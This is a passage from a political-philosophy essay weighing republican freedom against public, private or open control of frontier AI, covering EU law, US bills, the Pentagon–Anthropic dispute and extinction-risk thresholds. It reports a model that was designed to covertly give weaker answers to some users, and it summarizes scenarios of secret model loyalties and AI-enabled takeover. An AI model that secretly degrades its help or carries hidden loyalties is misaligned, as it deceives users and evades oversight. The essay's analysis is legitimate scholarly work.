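The act only partly meets the condition that criteria be published. The compute threshold and the duties are public, but the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold using a list of broader factors. It may order a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The act adds no specific trigger for withdrawing a model, which is a harsher step and need only be "necessary and appropriate". The courts would require a withdrawal to be proportionate, but nobody knows how much they would defer to the Commission on a technical question.

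Another weakness is that a restriction on a model has no automatic expiry date, although the Commission must give a company a deadline when it asks for access to a model. A full court case can take years, by which time the model would be obsolete. A judge can suspend a decision in the meantime, and that may be the only part of the appeal that matters to an AI company.

The legislative override is also weaker than it seems. Parliament and the national governments can block a change to the threshold or revoke the Commission's power to change it. But to amend the act itself, they would normally need a proposal from the Commission, even if the amendment would restrain the Commission.

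The public has fewer rights than developers. A business that builds products on somebody else's model can complain to the Commission that the developer has broken the rules. To challenge a decision in the EU's courts, an ordinary user would have to show that it affected them individually, which is very difficult. So the act protects AI companies from the Commission better than it protects other people when the Commission wrongly decides not to act against a company.

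American developers have no vote in Europe, so Pettit could object to the Commission's power over them even if Lovett did not. But they can find out what the European rules are, which they could not do under the American system.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed any of the AI licensing or testing bills before it. Those still pending when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In September, Duball described Congress as deadlocked and Trump as opposed to federal legislation, so the new Democratic majorities may need Republican votes to override a veto.

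The bills differ a good deal in how well they would control officials. The Sanders–Casar bill would supply a statutory basis but would not meet the condition of published criteria, because the head of the agency could define "advanced" AI alone. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does better on that condition because Congress would have to approve any new definition. The bill that senators were drafting in September would add an appeal to a federal court, the condition the others most depend on.

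In August, the Center for American Progress described two more bills, the recently introduced Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. Neither has become law. The Center wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

Those are good standards for judging a kill switch. Officials could have the power to shut down a model within an hour without dominating its developer if they had to give a judge their reasons within days and the order expired unless the judge extended it. If Congress gave them the same power without requiring a judge's review or an expiry date for orders, the law would resolve the doubts about the legal basis of Lutnick's letter but leave the other defects in place.

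## Is public control of AI worse than private control or wide access?

A republican comparing public control, private control and wide access has to ask who ends up with unchecked power over whom. Secretary Lutnick's letter showed how much power one official could have over an AI company. If no official had that power, the company would decide by itself who could use its models and for what. If nobody could restrict powerful models, some people could use them against everyone else.

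Earlier republicans wrote more often about kings than about private masters, but Pettit worries about both. He wants the law to protect wives from husbands, workers from employers and consumers from corporations, and he wants citizens to control the state that provides this protection.

Taking power over AI from either companies or the government often gives it to the other. Suppose an AI company cuts off a newspaper that criticized it. A law could let an agency order the company to restore the newspaper's access. But if the agency could choose which customers to help, newspapers would have to stay on good terms with the agency instead. Abolishing the agency would again leave the company free to cut off its critics.

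The state and the companies can also make each other stronger. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Stead and Hobbs. A government that wanted to deny AI to its critics would need to pressure only a few firms, which is much easier than pressuring thousands.

### What a company can do to its users

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and risks, described an unusual safeguard. If a user seemed to want help building a frontier model, Fable would deliberately give a weaker answer without the user knowing. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

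Researchers were furious. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. Within two days the company had apologized and changed the policy. Fable would still not help with such requests, but Anthropic would pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company wanted a restriction because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker precautions. It gave a separate reason for hiding the safeguard in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to build. A hidden one could be narrower, catch fewer innocent requests and be ready sooner.

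These may be good reasons, but the original policy was still interference under Pettit's theory, because it misled people about what they were getting. Hiding the safeguard also took away the usual remedy against a bad supplier, which is to switch to another. A researcher who knows that Fable won't help can try another model, but one who gets a poor answer may conclude that the idea was bad. So the new policy reduced Anthropic's power a little, since users could now tell when to go elsewhere.

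But Anthropic still decides alone which research its best model will help with, and it could hide a safeguard again. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that the real problem was the company's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make", rather than a bad decision. The 0.03% figure doesn't resolve this complaint, because it is an estimate of how often Anthropic expected to interfere, not how often it could have.

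Public anger restrained Anthropic this time, and Pettit accepts that fear of other people's disapproval can sometimes be enough protection. But the critics knew about the policy only because the company had disclosed it, and several of them were too prominent to ignore easily. An unknown graduate student who noticed that Fable's answers had got worse would have had much less influence.

How much any of this matters depends on whether users have alternatives. There are several good AI models, but many depend on the same suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a choice of products can hide dependence on a single cloud provider or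 chipmaker. If a cloud company refused to serve a political party, the party might gain nothing by switching to another chatbot on the same cloud.

A large market share isn't domination in itself. Marciniak thinks private power threatens people's rights most when four conditions hold together:

- people need the service to take part in economic or social life;
- they can't easily replace the provider;
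- they can't see how it makes its decisions;
- they have no effective way to get a decision reviewed.

A republican could adopt this list almost unchanged, since none of the conditions depends on how well the company treats people. Users could not see Fable's original safeguard or appeal against it, but few people build frontier models, and those who do could use a rival company's model. If most newspapers and schools came to rely on one company's AI, all four conditions could hold for millions of people.

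### What the state can do to a company

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began before the export order, the government and the company each objected to the other's power. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out using its AI, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts.

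Beyond refusing to buy Claude, the government told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even nonmilitary business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, made the case against Anthropic in a memorandum. He wrote that the company could alter Claude's safeguards and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael said this made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote kill switch.

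In republican terms, the Pentagon did not want to depend on a company's goodwill. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". It says officials who answer to the American people should set the terms of war. This argument is serious because if an elected government could fight only when its software supplier approved, voters would have less control over war than they are supposed to have.

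But the Pentagon could end its dependence by buying AI from another supplier. By June it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk. It did not need to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military to do this.

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, and the courts disagreed about the results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation he had made under one of them. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and penalized it without due process, according to MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026). She called the record the government offered to justify its actions "slim".

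In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which relied on a broader law from 2018 and concerned the use of Claude in the department's own systems, including by contractors. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law was about what a supplier could do to its product, whatever its motives. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deceptive sabotage, not a supplier that was open about its restrictions, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

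A republican can agree with the majority that good intentions don't make Anthropic's power harmless, but the same is true of Hegseth's power. Even if he sincerely wanted to protect the country, every contractor now has a reason to please him. When Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, it made this complaint, arguing that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

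Ordinary Americans may have had more at stake than either side. Anthropic's contract gave them some protection against mass surveillance, but only as long as the company insisted on it, and only against surveillance that used Claude. A law against such surveillance would protect them no matter who supplied the software. A republican should want people to have this protection without depending on a company for it.

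### What if everyone had powerful models?

If companies published the weights of their best models, they would lose much of their power over users, since nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have copied. But people could then run those models without safeguards. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing programs that exploit software flaws, while Fable 5, with its safeguards on, did about as well as Opus 4.8.

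These tests measure what people could do with a model, not how many attacks they have carried out. Republicans care about that ability. If ten thousand strangers could each use AI to shut down your local hospital, would they dominate you?

Pettit would probably say that some of them do. He thinks that a mugger dominates his victim, even if the mugger has little power in general and has power over this victim only because they happened to meet in a park. A hacker who had a working attack on your hospital and could use it at will would be in a similar position.

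In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) disagrees, asking whom the mugger is supposed to dominate. If he dominates everybody in the park whom he could shoot, domination is so common that the term is not very informative. If he dominates only the person he is pointing his gun at, domination seems to be just interference. Pettit narrows the problem by requiring the mugger to know he can interfere with someone, but Gädeke doesn't think this solves it.

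Her own answer is that people dominate others only when laws, norms or social practices give them their power. A rapist in a society that treats men and women as equals may be able to overpower a woman when nobody is around, but he loses that ability once somebody arrives who will stop him. In a society whose police and courts don't take rape seriously, he can get away with it whoever is watching. Gädeke says he dominates women only in the second society.

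On Gädeke's view, a world full of hackers could be dangerous without anyone dominating anyone. If the police caught most attackers and hospitals had good defenses, an occasional successful attack would be a crime like any other. It would be different if some governments sheltered hackers, or if nobody could trace them. She thinks domination is likely to be pervasive where weak law enforcement leads to endemic violence, and the same seems true of endemic hacking.

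Someone with a gun to their head surely seems, for those few minutes, to be completely in another person's power. Gädeke's view seems to explain how a mugging differs from slavery better than it explains what is wrong with a mugging. But she and Pettit would agree about most policies. Both have reason to care whether attackers can act with impunity, and neither would be satisfied if hackers just happened to leave hospitals alone for a year. They would disagree about a lone hacker in a well-policed country who had found a way into a hospital that nobody else knew.

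Giving everyone AI to defend themselves would help but might not be enough. Gädeke argues that a weapon doesn't give its owner equal standing if society still treats the owner as a legitimate target. If the police ignored attacks on a minority's websites, a good defensive model would help its members, but they would still lack the police protection that other citizens had.

Patients could also complain to the state. Pettit points out that people can have a complaint about domination even with no wrongdoer to blame, and can address it to a state that could have put things right. But a state that tried to prevent every AI-assisted attack might need the kind of universal monitoring that Herd warned about.

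### Could a small group seize power?

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, described some of the main fears in an interview with the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In one scenario, the head of an AI company secretly makes its models loyal to him, and each generation of models builds the same loyalty into the next. The company sells the models to the government and the army, and he then uses them to take over. In another scenario, a president has the government's AI trained to obey him instead of the law, and then cancels the next election.

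Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. Hadshar also expects ordinary people to lose much of their bargaining power if AI can do their jobs. She thinks power could become concentrated without a coup if a country still held elections but a few companies shaped what voters knew and who could run. She wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving, because her argument depends on AI eventually doing most human work.

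These are forecasts, and evidence could strengthen or weaken them. For example, we should worry less about secret loyalties if auditors became good at finding them. But one republican complaint doesn't depend on anyone attempting a coup. Once a government no longer needs police officers who might refuse an order, its citizens have lost a check on it, even if the president is a committed democrat.

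Secret loyalties are a greater danger when one company is far ahead, while a president is more dangerous if the state controls the best AI. Wide access would make both kinds of takeover harder, because rivals and ordinary citizens would have capable AI too. But it wouldn't make everyone equally powerful. Hadshar expects rich people to have access to much more computing power, so a billionaire might be able to run a million copies of a model that you could run only once.

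### Exit, voting, courts and competition

| Check | State gatekeeper | A few companies | Powerful models for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | People would have to leave the country | Customers can leave if there is a good alternative | People can leave a provider, but not escape attackers |
| Voting | Citizens can replace the government, but foreigners cannot | Customers have no vote | Voters can demand better policing and defenses |
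| Courts | Can overrule officials, but may defer to them | Can enforce contracts and competition law | Can punish attackers whom the police catch |
| Competition | Other countries may offer AI, if the state allows it | Strong only if rivals have separate suppliers | Weakens providers, but does not stop attackers |

Neither public nor private control of AI is always worse. People have better ways of controlling a democratic state than of controlling a company, but they can usually stop dealing with a company more easily. An AI company with several strong rivals probably has less power over you than an agency that nobody can hold to account, but a company you can't do without may have more power over you than an agency whose decisions a court can reverse.

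Some of these checks are weaker than they look. Voters choose a government for many reasons and are unlikely to vote one out over a single AI license. Judges may be reluctant to overrule officials on national security. When the appeals court heard Anthropic's case in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Competition may also lead companies to cut corners on safety for fear of losing customers.

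### Could a mixture be better?

A country can combine these arrangements. It could let several companies build frontier models, require licenses only for the most dangerous ones, and pay for computers that independent researchers could use.

Having several projects helps only if they are independent. Five laboratories that rent their computers from the same cloud company could all lose access on the same day. A regulator could require cloud companies to serve AI developers on equal terms. Marciniak also recommends rules requiring different companies' systems to work together, so that customers can switch more easily.

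Public computing would give researchers another alternative to private laboratories. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe, which pool publicly funded computing power for many researchers. The BigScience collaboration has already trained an openly licensed language model on a public supercomputer. Konwinski wants to go further and build a research commons with enough computing power for frontier work. He accepts that it could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories. But it might still make researchers freer, because having a good alternative would give them less reason to fear losing their first choice.

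But whoever allocates time on the public computers would have power over researchers. A minister who could cancel any project at will would be one more gatekeeper. Garrido-Merchán draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Ostrom found that in the ones that lasted, most people affected by the rules could help change them, and the monitors were users or answered to them. A public computing center could follow this model by letting researchers elect the board that allocates time. Funding it for several years at once would make it harder for a minister to punish the board for an unwelcome decision. The public would also need some say, or the center might serve only the researchers.

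The state could divide oversight as well. One agency might decide which models are too dangerous to release, another might hear complaints from people a company had cut off from its AI, and a court might review both. But the independence of these bodies matters more than their number. If a president could fire the heads of both agencies at will, citizens would be little better off than with one.

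Dividing power also makes it slower to use. That delay is much of the appeal when officials want to punish a critic, but it could be disastrous if they had only a few hours to stop a dangerous model.

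## Does the objection survive a risk of human extinction?

Almost all republicans would give up some freedom to prevent human extinction. Pettit would make an exception to save millions of lives, and even Nozick left open whether people could violate rights to avoid a moral catastrophe. Many supporters of centralized AI control believe AI poses such a danger. A republican who accepts that some dangers justify unchecked power has to say how large and how likely the danger must be.

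### Limits that give way

Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. In 1989 the legal philosopher Michael Moore called himself a "threshold deontologist". *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) explains that, on Moore's view, you may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but you may, and perhaps must, if enough lives are at stake. The exception is mainly for preventing horrors, not for making people better off. By that standard, the danger of a deadly pandemic might justify an unchecked AI agency, but the promise of faster economic growth would not.

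One could instead say that the limits have no exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* entry quotes Kant as saying it is better that "the whole people should perish" than that anyone do an injustice. This is hard to accept when "the whole people" means everyone alive, because nobody would be left to treat justly.

A threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong suits republicans better than one that is the same for every wrong, because domination comes in degrees. Justifying an office that can refuse training runs at will should take a smaller danger than justifying one that can also read everyone's messages.

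Larry Alexander thinks any threshold is arbitrary. If you may torture someone to save a thousand people, why not to save nine hundred? Moore replied in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018, in a collection edited by Heidi Hurd) that the strongest obligation wins on both sides of the threshold. The duty not to torture is stronger than the duty to save two people, but weaker than the duty to save a million. This explains why there is a threshold, but not where it is. That may not matter much, since there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall either.

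Alexander's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives, and killing one innocent person would save 999 people. You would not be allowed to kill that person. But if you first pulled one more person into danger, you would reach the threshold, and then you would be allowed to kill the innocent person to save everybody else.

Something similar could happen in AI policy. Officials who wanted emergency powers would have a reason to let a danger grow if it fell just short of the threshold for granting them. Republicans could respond with a rule that nobody may gain power from a danger they caused or could easily have prevented. The rule would also count against an AI company that raced ahead of its rivals and then asked for sole control on the grounds that racing was dangerous.

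### A small chance of a very large disaster

In these examples we know how many people will die. With AI we have only a chance of disaster, and the obvious way to compare it with a threshold is to multiply that chance by the number of people who would die. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and even a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. Anyone who multiplies like this and sets the threshold at a thousand lives will therefore have to drop the objection in response to almost any story about how AI might kill everyone.

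Small risks add up, so a rule that ignores any risk below some level, such as 1%, can miss a large total risk. If twenty companies each run an independent 0.5% risk of causing human extinction, the chance that at least one causes it is about 9.5%. A government that applied the 1% threshold to each company separately would ignore all twenty.

A related problem is how to treat acts that might cross a moral limit. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers the options for someone who thinks the limit is absolute. If they forbid every act with any chance of crossing it, they must forbid criminal trials, since any court might punish an innocent person. If they forbid only acts that are certain to cross it, the limit will almost never apply. So they will probably choose a level of risk in between, above which an act is forbidden.

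The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case that Frank Jackson and Michael Smith devised against that compromise. Two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You may shoot a murderer, but not someone who doesn't know what is about to happen. Suppose you may shoot if the chance of innocence is below 5%, and the chance is 4% for each skier. You may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is nearly 8%, so it seems you may not shoot both.

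Ronen Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the limit protects each person separately. On their view, you may shoot both skiers because neither faces more than a 4% risk of being an innocent victim. Huemer objects that, on this approach, it is better to put a great many people just below the permitted risk, so that some innocent person almost certainly dies, than to put one person just above it. Like Jackson and Smith, he also points out that the original problem comes back when several acts put the same person at risk.

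Small risks of domination usually add up across government powers, because the same citizens are subject to all of them. Suppose a country creates fifty agencies, and each has an independent 1% chance of escaping the control of courts and voters. The chance that at least one will escape is about 40%. A republican who accepts small risks of domination therefore has to judge an AI agency together with the powers the state already has.

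Some philosophers avoid a sharp cutoff by limiting how much good results can count. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives is never worth more than 100 points, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. On this view, you may never do something that is certain to kill an innocent person, but you may take up to a 10% risk of killing one if you would save enough people. A republican could similarly refuse to create any agency that is certain to be unchecked, but accept one with good courts and a 5% chance that they will fail. This makes the absolute claim workable, but it still implies that we should let everyone die rather than create an agency that is certain to be unchecked.

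AI developers also impose risks on people. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks you may expose someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Ordinary driving probably passes this test, since nearly everyone benefits from the roads. A company that risked everyone's lives mostly for its own profit would fail it. If nobody could stop the company, it would also have unchecked power over everyone, so republicans have their own reason to want a check on it.

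### Where each view changes its verdict

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unchecked AI authority would halve a 10% risk of human extinction but would have a 2% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Suppose also that permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction. The authority would then lower extinction risk by 5 percentage points, and the chance of tyranny would be as bad as 1 point of extinction risk, so the net benefit would be equivalent to lowering extinction risk by 4 points.

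- Someone who counts only results accepts the authority if the net benefit is above zero.
- A republican who weighs freedom against other goods also counts the loss of freedom under an authority that never becomes a tyranny. If that loss is worth 1 point, the net benefit must be above 1.
- A threshold deontologist might refuse until the net benefit reaches 3 points, which is equivalent to about 240 million expected deaths.

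| Extinction risk without the authority | Share of that risk it removes | Chance of permanent tyranny | Net benefit | Results only | Weighs freedom | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half | 2% | 4 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 6% | Half | 2% | 2 | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| 3% | Half | 2% | 0.5 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.1% | Half | 2% | −0.95 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
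| 10% | A quarter | 2% | 1.5 | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| 10% | Half | 9% | 0.5 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10% | Half | 12% | −1 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

If the authority halves the risk of extinction but has a 2% chance of becoming a tyranny, someone who counts only results accepts it once the extinction risk is above 2%. The republican who weighs freedom accepts it above 4%, and the threshold deontologist accepts it at 8%. Someone who holds the absolute claim refuses it in every case.

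The last two columns differ only in how large a benefit they require. This illustrates another worry about threshold deontology, that it may just weigh results while giving extra weight to your own wrongdoing. It also means that Alexander's complaint applies to more than thresholds, since the republican's 1 point is no easier to justify than the threshold deontologist's 3.

Nobody has reliable figures for the first column. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines how an AI failure might spread and get past each safeguard until it became an existential catastrophe, but it doesn't estimate a probability of extinction. It stresses that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole sequence. For example, showing that AI can cause severe disruption doesn't show that nobody would survive it.

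The table also leaves out the option republicans would like best, an authority controlled by courts and legislators. Suppose court hearings slowed the authority down, so that it removed 45% of a 10% risk instead of 50%, but also cut the chance of tyranny from 2% to 0.5%. The net benefit would be 4.25 points, compared with 4 points from the unchecked authority, so even someone who counted only results should keep the courts. Justifying unchecked power requires showing both that AI might kill everyone and that checks on the authority would make that a good deal more likely.

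### The vulnerable world

The strongest argument for intrusive control comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Bostrom hypothesizes that if we keep inventing things, we will eventually gain abilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless we get much better at policing individuals and making governments cooperate.

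One of his examples is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would want to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. Nobody could keep glass, metal and batteries away from them. An AI model that let anyone design a pandemic would pose the same problem.

To stop such people, a state might have to watch everybody. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. AI would interpret the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's income. Every country would have to take part, because a single person in a country that refused could start a pandemic that killed billions.

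Bostrom also explains why we may not be able to wait for an emergency before building a surveillance system. The system would take years to build, but a scientific article might reveal an easy way to cause mass destruction and leave only hours or days to respond. He suggests that a state could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", but thinks that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

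Even if it were never used, the system would give whoever could turn it on power over everyone. Bostrom's best answer is a design in which several independent bodies must each agree before the system can operate. If the bodies were independent and the public controlled them, the system might not dominate anyone. But he also says that one superpower able to impose order on the world in an emergency would be enough for his hypothesis, and that arrangement would have no such check.

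Bostrom says his argument gives us one reason to build this, not that we should build it, and he leaves the other reasons for and against to other people. The disaster he has in mind is also smaller than extinction. As *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* notes, his definition of devastation starts at the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade. A republican who would accept universal surveillance only to prevent extinction could agree with his whole hypothesis and still reject the surveillance.

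Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to treating distant risks like immediate threats. A government can end its emergency measures when an enemy surrenders, but some risk of catastrophe will always remain, so measures against risks tend to spread and become permanent. They also fear that protecting humanity would fall to "a global security elite". Both worries seem reasonable, though the first is a forecast, and a law that made emergency powers expire would partly answer it.

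In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes first trying to map which technologies are dangerous, so that governments could target those instead of watching everybody. He adds that tyranny may create the people Bostrom fears, those who want mass destruction. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and the effect would have to be large to matter. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk of it by only 5% or 10%, because a few such people may be enough to cause it. By the same reasoning, doubling their number might not raise the risk much.

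### The Roman dictator

The republican tradition has its own provision for emergencies, the Roman dictatorship. When the Roman Republic faced a danger that its ordinary officials could not handle, the Senate could ask one of the two consuls to name a dictator. The dictator had a specific task, often to fight a war, and no colleague who could block his orders. He was supposed to resign when he finished the task, or after six months at the latest. According to tradition, the dictator Cincinnatus won his war in about two weeks and went back to his farm.

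Machiavelli defended the Roman dictatorship in his *Discourses on Livy*. He thought a republic without such an office would have to either obey its laws and perish or break them to survive, and that breaking them for a good purpose sets a precedent for breaking them for a bad one. He considered the office safe as long as the term was short and the dictator could not change the constitution. Both protections eventually failed. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit and rewrote the constitution, and Julius Caesar made himself dictator for life shortly before his murder.

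Like Bob's control of Andrea's alcohol cupboard, a temporary dictatorship can be compatible with republican freedom because the people subject to the power set its terms. An AI emergency law could work similarly. The legislature would declare the emergency and appoint someone to do one job, such as stopping a certain kind of training run. The power would end after six months unless the legislature renewed it. By contrast, Lutnick decided for himself that the danger from Fable justified his order, and he set no end date. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the agency that enforced the pause would also write the rules for ending it.

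Emergency powers granted for a war can lapse when the war ends, but the knowledge of how to build dangerous AI will remain. If better methods keep making powerful models cheaper to train, the emergency might be worse at every renewal, and after twenty renewals the power would no longer be temporary in practice. The legislature could require a larger majority for each renewal, but then a minority could end the controls while the danger was still growing.

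Others must also be able to remove the controller. Sulla could ignore the old limits because his army was loyal to him, and someone who controlled the only superintelligent AI might not even need an army. An emergency official should therefore be able to stop other people's projects but should not have a powerful AI of their own. A single dominant project can't be temporary in the Roman way unless someone outside it can take the AI away.

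### The dead are not free

Supporters of central control can reply that extinction would end the freedom of everyone alive and prevent anyone else from ever being free. This is a good reply, and it also shows why republicans cannot aim only to minimize domination. A world without people has no domination, so by that measure extinction would be the best possible result. Republicans must also want free people to exist, which gives them a strong reason to prevent extinction.

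A permanent tyranny could also prevent anyone from ever being free again. Bostrom himself warns that if a bad ideology captured a world government, it might be "game over for political progress", because the government might never let anyone try an alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome separate from extinction, and point out that people could suffer it while alive and prosperous.

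Unlike extinction, a tyranny might end. If it has a 1% chance of falling each year, it will almost certainly be gone within a thousand years. If AI soldiers and police cut that chance to 0.001%, the tyranny has a 99% chance of lasting that long. So evidence about whether rulers will still need human help is relevant to how bad a tyranny would be, as well as how likely it is.

How bad a permanent tyranny would be also depends on what we value. Someone who cares only about welfare might see hardly any loss in living under the kind ruler Herd describes, but a republican would still see a serious one. If the ruler were cruel, both might think tyranny worse than extinction. If tyranny were three times as bad as extinction, the net benefit in the first row of the table would be 5 − 6 = −1, and nobody would accept the authority.

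### Enforcing a halt

The halt to AI research that Sparrow favors would need an enforcer, who could dominate us too. He can answer that we would be exchanging a master we could never remove for one we might control. This is a good answer as long as enforcement doesn't become so intrusive that people can no longer resist.

He likens an AI halt to the bans on chemical and biological weapons, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors who visit factories. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after joining the treaty that banned them. An AI ban without inspectors would threaten nobody's freedom, but governments could easily cheat.

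At first, inspectors might need to visit only a few large data centers. But if the computing power needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²² after nine years, too few to need approval under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Governments could then inspect smaller and smaller computers, eventually including the ones people use to write and organize, or they could restrict research into better methods, as the draft treaty does. Either way, the halt would start to interfere with basic liberties.

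A short halt would cause less of this trouble than a permanent one, and would be easier for a republican to accept if it gave people time to build institutions that could control AI. But it would also have to bind its enforcers. If the United States and China stopped everyone else's research and secretly continued their own, they could end up with the dominant project that the halt was meant to prevent. Inspectors from other countries would need access to American and Chinese military data centers, which neither government would readily allow.

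## Do opponents of AI licensing actually argue this way?

Few opponents of centralized AI control rely on the republican argument alone. Most combine it with predictions that control will go badly, and some don't use it at all. One way to sort their arguments is to ask whether each would still hold if central control worked well, meaning that it prevented disasters with acceptable downsides and nobody used the power for private ends.

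| Kind of argument | Typical complaint about AI licensing | Would it still stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad results | It won't stop dangerous AI, or it will hold back useful AI | No |
| Likely abuse | Officials will favor their friends and punish critics | No |
| Lack of legitimacy | Officials have no authority to do this, or can't justify it to the people it binds | Usually |
| Libertarian rights | It threatens people who have harmed nobody | Yes |
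| Unchecked power | Officials can refuse anyone, and nobody can overrule them | Yes |

A lack of legitimacy is easy to confuse with a lack of checks. An AI commissioner elected for life would have a mandate, but nobody could overrule or remove them. If a president opened a licensing office that no law authorized, but closed it as soon as a court told him to, the office would lack legitimacy even though a court could check it.

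An author's vocabulary can also mislead. People who warn about "concentration of power" may be worried only about bad results, such as high prices in a market with few sellers or one security flaw that could affect everybody at once.

### Arguments that control would backfire

In 2023 a white paper called "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing their developers. Jeremy Howard, who criticized Fable's hidden safeguard three years later, attacked the paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that controls could not work, because anyone who gets hold of a model can copy it, and because gamers around the world could pool their graphics chips to train one. He also argued that a few companies would own the full versions of the best models, and that everyone who wanted power would try to steal the models or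 get jobs at those companies. He feared that this imbalance of power could destroy society.

Nearly all of that fails the test. But Howard also complained that an "undemocratic licensing board" would have the final say over who could build the technology, which might make the board the most powerful group in the world. This complaint could pass, although he used it mainly to support a forecast that the industry would capture the board. It would be much weaker against a board that the public controlled.

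Parts of Howard's case are weaker now than when he made it. He thought that developing a model could not harm anyone, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. By August 2026 the Center for American Progress could point to numerous recent incidents of "rogue model hacking". Howard also put the cost of joining the leading developers at about $100 million, while Konwinski now puts the cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Only a few organizations can afford that, whether or not they need a license.

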